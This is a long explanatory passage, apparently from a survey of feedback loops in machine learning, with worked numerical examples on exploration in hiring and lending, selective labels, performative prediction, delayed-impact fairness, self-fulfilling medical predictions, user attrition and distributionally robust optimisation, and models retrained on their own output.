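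A more direct comparison found a smaller benefit. Among people who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, the company hired about 8.5% of those the exploring model scored above the median and 6.3% of the rest. These borderline candidates aren't typical of everyone the model would choose, but the smaller benefit is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

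The exploring model did not depend entirely on knowing applicants' race. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried a quota that made the standard model choose each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Only about 10% of those selected would have been hired, probably because the quota required a fixed number from each batch of 100, however strong its candidates were.

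The trial provides less evidence about learning over time. The models could add outcomes only for people whom recruiters had also interviewed, and the researchers found no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. In a separate simulation in which applicant quality changed, Li and colleagues found that exploring models learned about the changes more effectively.

### What exploration costs, and who bears the risk

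A simpler way for a lender to explore is to accept a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it makes 20 trial loans to the small group that it shut out after seven of ten borrowers repaid. If 17 or more of the new borrowers repay, the group's record rises to at least 24 out of 30, or 80%. A group with a true repayment rate of 85% has a 65% chance of passing this test, while one with a true rate of 60% has less than a 2% chance.

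The trial earns an average of $500 from the good group and loses $2,000 on the bad one. If only one shut-out group in five is good, testing all five costs the lender $7,500 on average. But if readmitting a good group leads to 1,000 more loans at an average profit of $25, the expected gain is 65% of $25,000, or $16,250. Exploration is profitable in this example, but it wouldn't be for a lender with few future customers or one that needs its profits this year.

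In the hiring study, exploration also led to a moderate estimated increase in interviews. The company would have needed about 3.7 interviews per hire with the exploring model, compared with 3.1 with the standard model and ten with its recruiters.

Random acceptance is less efficient than a bonus for uncertainty, because the lender uses some of its trials on people it already understands well. But the lender knows each person's chance of selection, so it can weight the results correctly. Random acceptance also doesn't depend on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which can be wrong when an applicant looks familiar on every recorded feature but differs in some way that the data omit.

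The more serious objection is that exploration puts people at risk for the benefit of later applicants. A candidate who fails an interview loses some time, but in the group that repays at 60%, about eight of the 20 trial borrowers would default and could end up with debts and damaged credit records. The lender could reduce the harm by making the loans small and writing off the losses. Continuing to refuse everyone also does harm, because it denies credit to people who would have repaid, although those people are harder to identify.

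In fraud detection, exploration means investigating people without a specific reason to suspect them. The Dutch checks delayed some new benefits by months, which could push families into financial difficulty, so an office that checks at random should keep paying people during the check. A bonus for unusual applicants would be especially unfair in a benefits office, because it would give members of small groups more investigations, whereas in hiring it gives them more interviews. Random selection at least spreads the investigations across everyone.

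### Estimating the missing outcomes

If exploration is too costly or risky, the decision-maker can try to estimate how the people it refused would have turned out. The crudest method is to count them all as failures. Li and colleagues say this is a common approach in hiring software, but they rejected it because it treats a recruiter's decision as a measure of the candidate's quality. For the bank that approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and was repaid by 540, counting the 400 refusals as defaults would cut the repayment rate from 90% to 54%.

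A better method estimates the missing outcomes from those of similar people who were accepted, as the hiring study did. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance. Recruiters are inconsistent enough to meet this condition, but a lender that applies a strict threshold accepts nobody below it, so it has no outcomes for people comparable to those it rejects.

Without such evidence, the bank can still calculate limits on the overall repayment rate. The rate is 54% if none of the 400 would have repaid and 94% if all of them would have. If the bank has good reason to believe that between 50% and 80% of them would have repaid, the range narrows to 74–86%.

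Valdrighi and colleagues build this reasoning into retraining. Their method uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants and makes a pessimistic assumption about the rest, within a range that the lender supplies for each person's chance of repaying. For a common type of model, they prove that after one retraining

distance from the fully informed model ≤ (R/γ) × the average of (refused × width of range).

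"Refused" is 1 for people the lender refused and 0 for everyone else, R limits the size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4. If it narrows each range to 0.3, the average falls to 0.12. In a simulation of lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. But the guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true values, so a lender that sets them too low for some group can bring the bias back.

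Missing outcomes also make it harder to tell whether a system is fair. Suppose two groups each contain 900 applicants who would repay, and the lender accepts 800 of them from one group and 400 from the other. The true acceptance rates for good applicants are 89% and 44%, but the lender can't calculate them because its repayment records cover only the 1,200 who got loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore warns against measuring such gaps among accepted people alone, and instead uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes. That model may be wrong about people unlike those the lender accepted. Overall acceptance rates are easier to compare because they don't require outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much an evaluator can learn about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the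 test data lack some outcomes.

None of these methods helps if the recorded outcomes are unfair. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, argues that a model trained to predict success at a technology company that is hostile to women and Black people may learn that they are unlikely to succeed there. The company then hires fewer of them, and its next records seem to confirm the prediction. Gebru's example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after it penalised applications containing the word "women's", though she doesn't provide data showing that the bias grew as the tool retrained.

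The hiring study has a version of this problem, because it measured candidates' quality by whether the company's managers hired them. If the managers were prejudiced, exploration would give more candidates an interview but would also teach the model which candidates the managers tended to reject. The company would have to make the managers' decisions fairer, or train on a measure of performance that didn't depend on their opinions.

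## When people change in response to predictions

Even when a lender sees whether a borrower repaid, the interest rate it charged may have affected repayment. Predictions can also change who supplies the data, because people whom a system serves badly may stop using it.

### A loan score that makes itself true

Suppose a bank charges more interest to people with a higher predicted risk, and the extra cost makes them more likely to default:

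default risk = base rate + ½ × predicted risk.

The base rate, meaning the default risk at the bank's standard interest rate, is 10% in group 1 and 12% in group 2. The bank trains its first model on loans at the standard rate, so the model predicts 10% and 12%. Each later version learns from the defaults that occurred under the previous one.

| Version | Predicted, group 1 | Defaulted, group 1 | Predicted, group 2 | Defaulted, group 2 | Gap in defaults |
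|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 12% | 18% | 3 points |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 18% | 21% | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.8% | 21% | 22.5% | 3.8 points |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 24% | 24% | 4 points |

The gap has doubled from the original 2 points, and every prediction now matches the actual risk. If *s* is the strength of the response, here ½, the risk settles at the base rate divided by 1 − *s*. The gap grows by the same factor, so a response of 0.1 widens it by 11% and a response of 0.9 makes it ten times as large. The ratio between the groups' risks stays at 6 to 5, so a bank that tracked only relative risk would miss the change.

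A gap can also appear between groups that start out equal. If both groups have a base rate of 10%, but members of group 2 have less savings and respond with a strength of 0.6, group 1 settles at 20% and group 2 at 25%.

More data of the same kind can't reveal the problem. A second bank could have predictions that don't affect borrowers and two groups whose base rates really are 20% and 24%. In the long run, its records would match the first bank's, with the same predictions and the same share of defaults, so any measure of accuracy or fairness calculated from those records would give the same result for both. To tell them apart, each bank would have to charge some borrowers a rate that didn't depend on the prediction. If each offered the standard rate to a random sample of borrowers, the two groups would default at rates of 10% and 12% at the first bank, and 20% and 24% at the second.

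The first bank gets an early warning when its model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default and 15% do. But a weakening economy would produce the same error, and the usual response is to retrain. Retraining corrects the error by raising the prediction, which raises the risk of default again.

### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of such cases. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. They instead make the distribution a function of the model, D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) is the mix of features and outcomes that results from using that model. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

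next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ),

where the *loss* is a penalty for errors, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again, as happens at 20% and 24%. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is tested on the data it would produce.

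These can be very different models. Count a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. In the loan example, a prediction *p* for a group with base rate *b* has an average squared error of

b + p × (½ − 2b).

For group 1 this is 0.10 + 0.3p, which is lowest when *p* is zero. The optimal model therefore predicts that nobody will default. It is wrong about the 10% who do, but its error is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable model, because cheaper loans prevent half of the defaults.

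The optimal model has the lowest prediction error, but it isn't necessarily good for borrowers. For a group with a base rate of 30%, the error is 0.30 − 0.1*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 1. The optimal model therefore predicts that everyone in the group will default, the bank charges them accordingly, and 80% default, compared with 60% under the stable model. A bank that minimised this kind of error could push people into default because doing so makes their outcomes easier to predict.

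Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly and the loss meets certain conditions. In the loan example, their limit on this distance is 50 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee much. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can even have the highest loss of all the available models when each is tested on the data it would produce.

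### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

- ε is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The shift is an *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of soil. In the loan example, raising a prediction by 10 points turns 5 in every 100 borrowers from repayers into defaulters, so ε is 0.5.
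- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards around its lowest point. If the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move the best parameters a long way.
- β is the *smoothness*, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

Squared error has a slope of 2 × (prediction − outcome), so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The bank's model settles because ε is 0.5, which is less than 1. Each retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance to the stable model, which is half here, so the prediction for group 1 gets within 0.1 points of 20% after seven retrainings.

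If the response were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predictions for group 1 would rise from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, and soon the bank would expect everyone to default. Other systems never settle. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts a clear road, an app that retrains on the previous day's traffic will alternate between the two predictions and always be wrong.

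An operator can use the theorem to check whether the model will stop changing, but not whether the final model will be fair. For example, a response of 0.9 satisfies the convergence condition but makes the gap between the groups ten times as large.

*Performative prediction* also covers people who change their features to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could, at a cost, change features such as their number of credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. Repeated retraining can settle on a stable model here too, if applicants respond weakly enough to the model.

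Real data rarely depend entirely on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies cases where only part of the data responds to the model, and finds that the limit on ε rises to γ / ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share of the data that doesn't respond. If half of the bank's borrowers had a rate that didn't depend on their score, and the bank pooled all its records, the limit would double from 1 to 2. The predictions would settle at about 13.3% and 16%, so the gap would grow from 2 points to 2.7 instead of 4.

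### A fairness rule that lowers credit scores

If decisions change people, a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group can affect its members in unexpected ways. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) compares three lending policies by their effect on each group's average credit score. The first maximises the bank's profit. The second, *demographic parity*, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. The third, *equal opportunity*, requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

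In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A person who repays with probability *r* can therefore expect a change of

75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150,

which is positive only if *r* is above 67%. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80%. Lending to people between 67% and 80% costs the bank money but raises their scores on average, and this is where a fairness rule can help. If the rule makes the bank lend to many people below 67%, it can lower the group's average.

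Suppose 20 of a group's 100 members each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, another 30 have a 50% chance, and the rest have lower chances. A profit-maximising bank lends only to the first 20, and the group's average credit score rises by 10.5 points. If demographic parity requires the bank to lend to 50 members, the average instead falls by 0.75 points.

A bank might lend that freely because it must use the same lending rate for both groups and chooses the one that earns the most overall. If the other group is much larger and has higher scores, making fewer good loans to that group costs the bank more than making some bad loans to the smaller one.

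Liu and colleagues tested the policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much, it didn't, because the bank was so cautious that even the higher lending rate left out most people who were likely to default. Equal opportunity didn't lower the group's average in either case. Liu and colleagues prove that it can under other conditions, and that it can also lead to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than maximising profit would.

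This is a reason to choose fairness rules carefully, but it doesn't justify abandoning them. If the bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's ability to repay, both rules become more likely to help, because the bank was lending too little. The model also leaves out any effect a refusal has on the applicant. Someone refused a loan to repair the car they need for work could lose far more than a few points on a credit score.

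Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead lend to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible, within a fixed limit on lost profit. To do this, the bank must know how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes this requirement with a method that learns from records of what happened after an existing model's decisions, but the bank must have followed its borrowers long enough to collect those records.

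The simulation covers only one round of lending. If the bank then retrained or kept the same threshold, the lower scores would count against the group in the next round.

### Fair in training, unfair in use

A model can also pass a fairness test before deployment and fail it afterwards. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Mishler and Dalmasso that found this effect. It also describes a later study by Jin and colleagues, which reached a similar conclusion and proposed an algorithm to keep a model fair through successive deployments. Zezulka and Genin studied the conditions under which a model stays fair without such an algorithm.

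The loan example shows how a model can become unfair. If both groups have a base default rate of 10%, the first model predicts 10% for everyone and is equally accurate for both. With responses of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, the default rates rise to 15% and 16%, so the model underestimates group 2's rate by more. Retraining will eventually make the model accurate for both groups again, but only with higher charges for group 2.

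One proposed solution is to choose decisions that lead people to change in ways that eventually remove the differences between groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead assumes that the underlying differences are fixed, and designs a two-stage mechanism that makes decisions fair despite them. It also makes explicit that solutions of this kind rely on treating the groups differently. This is a serious obstacle in lending, where separate thresholds for each group may face legal challenges, as Liu and colleagues note.

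These results are theorems and simulations, so they show what can happen if people respond in a particular way, but not how strongly people respond in practice. Medicine and education offer better opportunities to study that.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals use prediction models to help decide whom to treat. They usually judge a model partly by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

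van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this measure can improve because the model is harming people. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

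Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy or a 25% chance without it. Under the old policy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the change, 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.68 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

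Checking the model's calibration instead would catch this at first. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Here only 25% do. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 25% and be calibrated again, and the case for withholding radiotherapy will look even stronger. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that was calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any patient's outcome through treatment. A useful model therefore ought to be miscalibrated after deployment, and routine retraining removes this evidence that it changed outcomes.

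A useful model can also appear to fail because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model identifies people with a 20% risk of a heart attack, doctors give them a drug, and their risk falls to 10%, the same as everyone else's. The model's AUC drops to 0.5. A hospital that saw only this figure might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks. If the hospital instead retrained the model on the new data, the new version would no longer flag these patients, doctors would stop prescribing the drug, and their risk would rise back to 20%.

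So a change in AUC means little unless the hospital knows how it treated patients before. In the radiotherapy example, the rise revealed harm because everyone had previously received the treatment. If nobody had received it and the hospital started treating patients with a good prognosis, a similar rise would mean the treatment was helping them.

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, some with AUC gains of more than 0.1. But they used no patient data, and their theorems cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating either everyone or nobody. They recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and then compares patient outcomes rather than prediction accuracy.

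A harmful prediction can also persist after the facts that supported it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that decides who can receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant less than a 10% chance of survival, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO. If the technology then improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO to treat them.

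A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. For example, a patient may die after doctors withdraw treatment, when the illness would have killed them anyway. Their record looks the same as that of a patient who died after treatment was withdrawn but whom treatment would have saved.

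*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from cases where doctors continued treatment despite a poor prediction. This would weaken the loop, but doctors probably make such exceptions for patients who seem stronger than the recorded data suggest. A model trained on these cases could be too optimistic about everyone else.

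### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. That was the aim in Wisconsin, where from 2012 to 2023 the state used a model to warn schools which pupils might not finish high school. The model used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race, and school counsellors used the results to decide which pupils to look at first.

Juan Perdomo, who led the work on performative prediction, also led the main evaluation of the system Wisconsin public schools use to predict which students will graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used records of over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021 and found that the predictions were accurate. About 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk.

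To test whether the labels had any effect, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the state's fixed cut-offs between risk categories. These pupils are almost alike, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. Moving into a higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the warnings may have helped a little or not at all.

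The interval is also evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect. If teachers had given up on pupils labelled high-risk, those pupils should have graduated less often than similar pupils without the label, and the data make a fall of more than about 2% unlikely. This result applies only to pupils near a cut-off, and teachers might treat pupils with far higher scores differently.

One likely explanation for the small effect is that schools often lacked the guidance or money to act on a warning. About two thirds of them regularly logged on to see the predictions, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave no firm instructions on what to do next and didn't systematically record what schools did. A model retrained without such records can't distinguish a pupil who was never in danger from one who graduated because a counsellor stepped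 in, and it may learn that pupils like the second one don't need help.

The system could still have been unfair without any loop. Its predictions were more accurate for non-White pupils than for White pupils, but Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that the differences could lead schools to prioritise White pupils over non-White pupils who were equally at risk. They also argue that the state didn't need individual predictions. Information about schools and districts identified suitable pupils about as well, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

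In Wisconsin, an accurate and widely used model had little measurable effect on the people it described. A claim that people respond as strongly as the ½ in the loan example therefore needs evidence in each case. A response that strong seems more plausible where a score automatically determines a decision, such as an interest rate, than where a busy counsellor may not read the score.

### When badly served users leave

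The second kind of response changes who is in the data. A pupil can't easily leave the school system because of a bad prediction, but someone whose phone misunderstands their accent can stop dictating messages to it. Pagan and colleagues' simulated recommender lost most of one group this way. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) worked out the general conditions under which this happens.

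For each group, they calculate the expected number of users in the next round as

λ(t + 1) = λ(t) × ν(R) + b.

Here λ(t) is the number of users now, R is the group's average loss under the current model, ν(R) is the share of users who stay when the average loss is R, and *b* is the number of newcomers. The company then retrains on the new mix of users.

If a group's loss stays the same, its size settles at b/(1 − ν), where b is the number of people who join each month and ν is the share of users who stay. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every month, and the share who leave equals the model's error rate. With an error rate of 20% for both, each group settles at 5,000 users. With rates of 10% and 40%, the groups settle at 10,000 and 2,500, so the second group supplies half of the newcomers but only a fifth of the users. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all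 users, so the next model will probably serve the second group even worse.

Even groups that start out equal may not stay equal. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a balance between *k* groups of the same size and with the same loss is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν) / (−ν′).

The left side, ρ, measures how much a small change in the mix of users widens the gap between the groups' losses after retraining. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the slopes of each group's loss and the curvature of the overall loss. On the right, 1 − ν is the share of users who leave each round, and −ν′ is how much retention falls for each extra unit of loss.

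A hypothetical audio service plays everything at one speed. Group 1 wants a setting of −1 and group 2 wants +1. The setting is always the average of current users' preferences, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their preference. With equal groups, the setting is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If retention is e^(−loss), 37% of users stay each round. Then ρ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. Any small imbalance grows by about 10% a round, until the service suits one group, determined by chance, and has hardly any users from the other.

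Surprisingly, the balance becomes stable if users are twice as sensitive, so that retention is e^(−2 × loss). The right side rises to 6.4 because only 14% of users stay, and the rest of the next round's users are newcomers drawn equally from both groups. Steady recruitment can therefore protect a group that an established service with few newcomers would lose. This assumes that newcomers haven't heard about the bad service, since the equation keeps *b* constant.

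### Training for the worst-served users

A company could respond by training on whichever group has the highest loss, but it often doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), doesn't need this information. It minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the users could produce, within a set distance of the actual mix. If that distance is large enough for the smallest group the company wants to protect, this worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss of every group it wants to protect.

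In practice, training minimises the average of

(loss − η)² for each example with a loss above η, and 0 for the rest.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) counts only the part of each example's loss above a threshold η and squares it, which gives extra weight to the examples with the highest losses. Suppose the majority is 90% of users. Model 1 has a loss of 1 for the majority and 5 for the minority, for an average of 1.4. Model 2 has losses of 1.6 and 2, for an average of 1.64. Ordinary training minimizes the average, so it favors model 1. With η set to 1, model 1 scores 0.1 × 4² = 1.6 and model 2 scores 0.9 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.42, so DRO selects model 2.

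In a simulation with two equal groups, a model trained the ordinary way was accurate for both at first. In most runs, its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept accuracy for that group at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested the method on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African American English and Standard American English. For each of five mixes of the two dialects, they trained one system with ordinary training and one with DRO. Each of 1,000 crowd workers used one of the ten systems to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, then rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds.

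For the African American English tweets, DRO raised the median rating from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Under the retention equation, this would double the group's long-run size, from 3.3 times the number of newcomers per round to 6.7 times. Ratings and retention for the other dialect fell slightly.

The workers were not recruited as speakers of the dialect they typed, and they copied other people's tweets instead of writing their own. Nobody left a real service, and saying "no" in a survey is easier than switching apps. The experiment is good evidence that the training method affects how useful the suggestions are in each dialect, but weaker evidence about how many users a company would lose.

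However, DRO usually raises the average loss, as in the two-model example, so most users may get slightly worse service. Hashimoto and colleagues defend this tradeoff by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Critics of Rawls object that his principle is too risk-averse, since it can justify large losses for many people to secure a small gain for a few.

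The company also has to guess the size of the smallest group it wants to protect. The smaller that group, the more DRO may focus on scattered hard examples that don't belong to any social group. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues say DRO is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has one especially awkward weakness: it gives extra weight to the data the model predicts worst, which includes mistakes and deliberate sabotage. It protects minority users but can also amplify trolls. A filter that discards unusual users keeps the trolls out, but can exclude minority users along with them. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could protect minority users and keep out trolls without knowing who the users are.

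## Models trained on their own output

When badly served users leave, a model loses data from the people who could have corrected it. Its training data can also fill up with its own output. People use software to tag photographs, translate pages and write text, and they post the results online. A developer who later collects those pages to train a new version usually can't tell which tags a person chose and which the software filled in.

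Developers noticed this problem well before chatbots became popular. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that researchers at Google worried that their translation system was training on its own translations. They began to *watermark* its output by hiding a pattern in it that software can detect later. Later language models train on text from the internet, which now includes generated text on programming sites such as GitHub and discussion sites such as Reddit, as *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) points out.

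### Two thirds nurses

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women who work in health care that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. People have tagged two thirds of the photographs "nurse" and one third "doctor". A model can learn those proportions but can't distinguish the photographs tagged "nurse" from those tagged "doctor".

If the model always gives the most likely answer, it tags every new photograph "nurse". Once it has tagged as many photographs as people did, nurses make up 83% of the collection, up from 67%. If the model *samples*, picking each answer at random in the proportions it has learned, the share stays at about 67%.

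However, sampling is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "nurse", so a developer who compares the two methods on accuracy alone will choose the one that amplifies the bias.

Many text generators fall in between because they have a *temperature* setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in the proportions it has learned. At 0.9, a two-thirds chance of "nurse" becomes 68%, and at 0.3 it becomes 91%. Even at 0.9, the chance would reach 76% after five rounds if each new model learned only from the previous one's output.

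### A limit on the growth

Taori and Hashimoto study a loop with three steps:

1. The developer trains a first model on examples that people have labelled.
2. In each round, *m* new examples arrive with human labels and *k* arrive with the current model's labels.
3. The developer adds both to the old data, trains a new model from scratch on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

Amplification here means the difference between the human labels and the latest model's labels on one figure, such as the share of pictures labelled "nurse". The pictures always come from the same source, so only the labels can drift.

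Taori and Hashimoto's result depends on a property they first called *consistent calibration* and renamed *uniform faithfulness* in the published version of their paper (2023). A training method has this property, with error δ, if its models' labels differ on average by at most δ from the labels they trained on. This must hold for any labels the pictures might have, because the labels change from round to round. The calibration test for a hospital's survival model is different because it compares predicted probabilities with outcomes.

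If δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, they prove that

amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ,

however many rounds the loop runs.

To see where this comes from, let *b* be the excess of "nurse" labels in the training data, compared with human labels. The next model can add at most δ, so its own labels have an excess of up to b + δ, while new human labels have none. The data stop drifting when each new batch has the same excess as the existing collection:

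b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ), which gives b = (k/m) × δ.

Adding the model's own error of δ gives the limit.

If the model supplies half of the new labels, the limit on amplification is twice the initial error. At 80% it is five times the error, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Without any new human labels, there is no limit. When the model supplies 80% of the labels, an initial error of 1 percentage point leads to at most 5 points of amplification. An error of 20 points gives a limit of 100 points, which rules nothing out because no share can change by more than that.

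A developer who keeps the old data approaches the limit very slowly. If *n* is the size of the collection after a round, the largest possible excess changes according to

new b = old b × (n − m)/n + δ × k/n.

If a developer starts with 20,000 human-labelled examples and adds 1,000 human-labelled and 4,000 model-labelled examples each round, amplification is at most 1.16 times δ after one round and 1.96 times δ after 13. It could reach four times δ only after about 4,500 rounds. If the developer instead trained each version on only the newest 5,000 examples, amplification could reach that level in seven rounds.

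Taori and Hashimoto couldn't measure δ for every possible set of labels, so in their experiments they estimated it from the first model's error. The true value may be higher, so the limits they calculated are useful as predictions but aren't guaranteed to hold.

### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

The first experiment used a collection of small pictures in ten categories, adjusted so that half showed dogs. The collection grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it supplied half, the increases were 0.3 and 2.4 points. Accuracy improved because each new version of the model had more data than the last.

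This stability may seem surprising because the classifier gave only its most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with a conjecture called *distributional generalization*. A classifier that has fitted its training data almost perfectly tends to label an ambiguous picture like the particular training pictures it most resembles. If two thirds of the similar training pictures are labeled "nurse", the classifier will answer "nurse" for about two thirds of the ambiguous ones, even though it never picks at random.

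The second experiment was about gender and used imSitu, a collection of pictures labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and with the people and objects involved. Earlier research had found that 67% of its cooking pictures were labelled as showing women, but a model trained on them gave that label to 84%. Taori and Hashimoto looked at all the activities where women made up 60–80% of the people in the data. The other experiment in the table used text.

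| What they tracked | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people labelled female, imSitu | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic text, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic text, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In all of these runs, the model supplied 80% of the new labels or text. The imSitu experiment ran for 16 rounds and the text experiment for 13.

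The first model added 20 of the 27 percentage points of gender bias in imSitu before any feedback, and the feedback loop added the other seven. When people supplied half of the new labels instead of a fifth, the final share labelled female was still 95%. Developers of such a system would gain more from correcting the first model than from collecting more human labels. The loop may have had a stronger effect than these figures suggest, because a share that starts at 90% has little room to rise. The bias also grew in the other direction. For activities where women made up 20–40% of the people in the data, the share labelled female fell below 10%.

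For the third experiment, the researchers retrained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences from the web, some of them toxic. They compared two ways of generating text. *Nucleus sampling* picks each word at random from the most likely candidates, in this case the smallest set whose combined probability reaches 90%. *Beam search* builds several promising versions of the sentence in parallel, in this case ten, and returns the most likely one.

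Toxicity didn't grow under either method. The first model already wrote less toxic text than people had, and under beam search the feedback loop reduced toxicity further. Feedback can therefore reduce a harmful trait if the model starts out with less of it than the data. In the published version, the researchers note that a training method guaranteed to make a model less biased than its data would likewise reduce bias further with each round.

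Beam search made the text much more repetitive, which the researchers tracked by counting quotation marks. Given the model's initial error, the formula's upper limit is about 4.8 quotation marks per text after 13 rounds, but the model produced 5.7. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if the error stays at or below the first model's, and beam search isn't guaranteed to meet that condition.

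### Making a model overfit on purpose

Taori and Hashimoto then used the conjecture about classifiers to design a remedy for beam search. They trained the language model five times as long, until it *overfitted*, meaning it learned its training examples in so much detail that it became worse at predicting new text. The final model's count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8.

This made the model much worse in other ways. Its *perplexity* on new text, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 32 to 599. A score for how well its completions fitted the opening of the sentence fell from 0.35 to 0.26. A quarter of its five-word sequences also appeared in the training data, up from 11%, which could expose any private information in that data.

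Nucleus sampling gave a slightly lower count of 0.6, with a fit of 0.29 and only 2% of sequences copied, so switching to sampling is the better remedy for text. Overfitting is more useful as evidence that the researchers had correctly identified why the loop was unstable.

### When rare groups disappear

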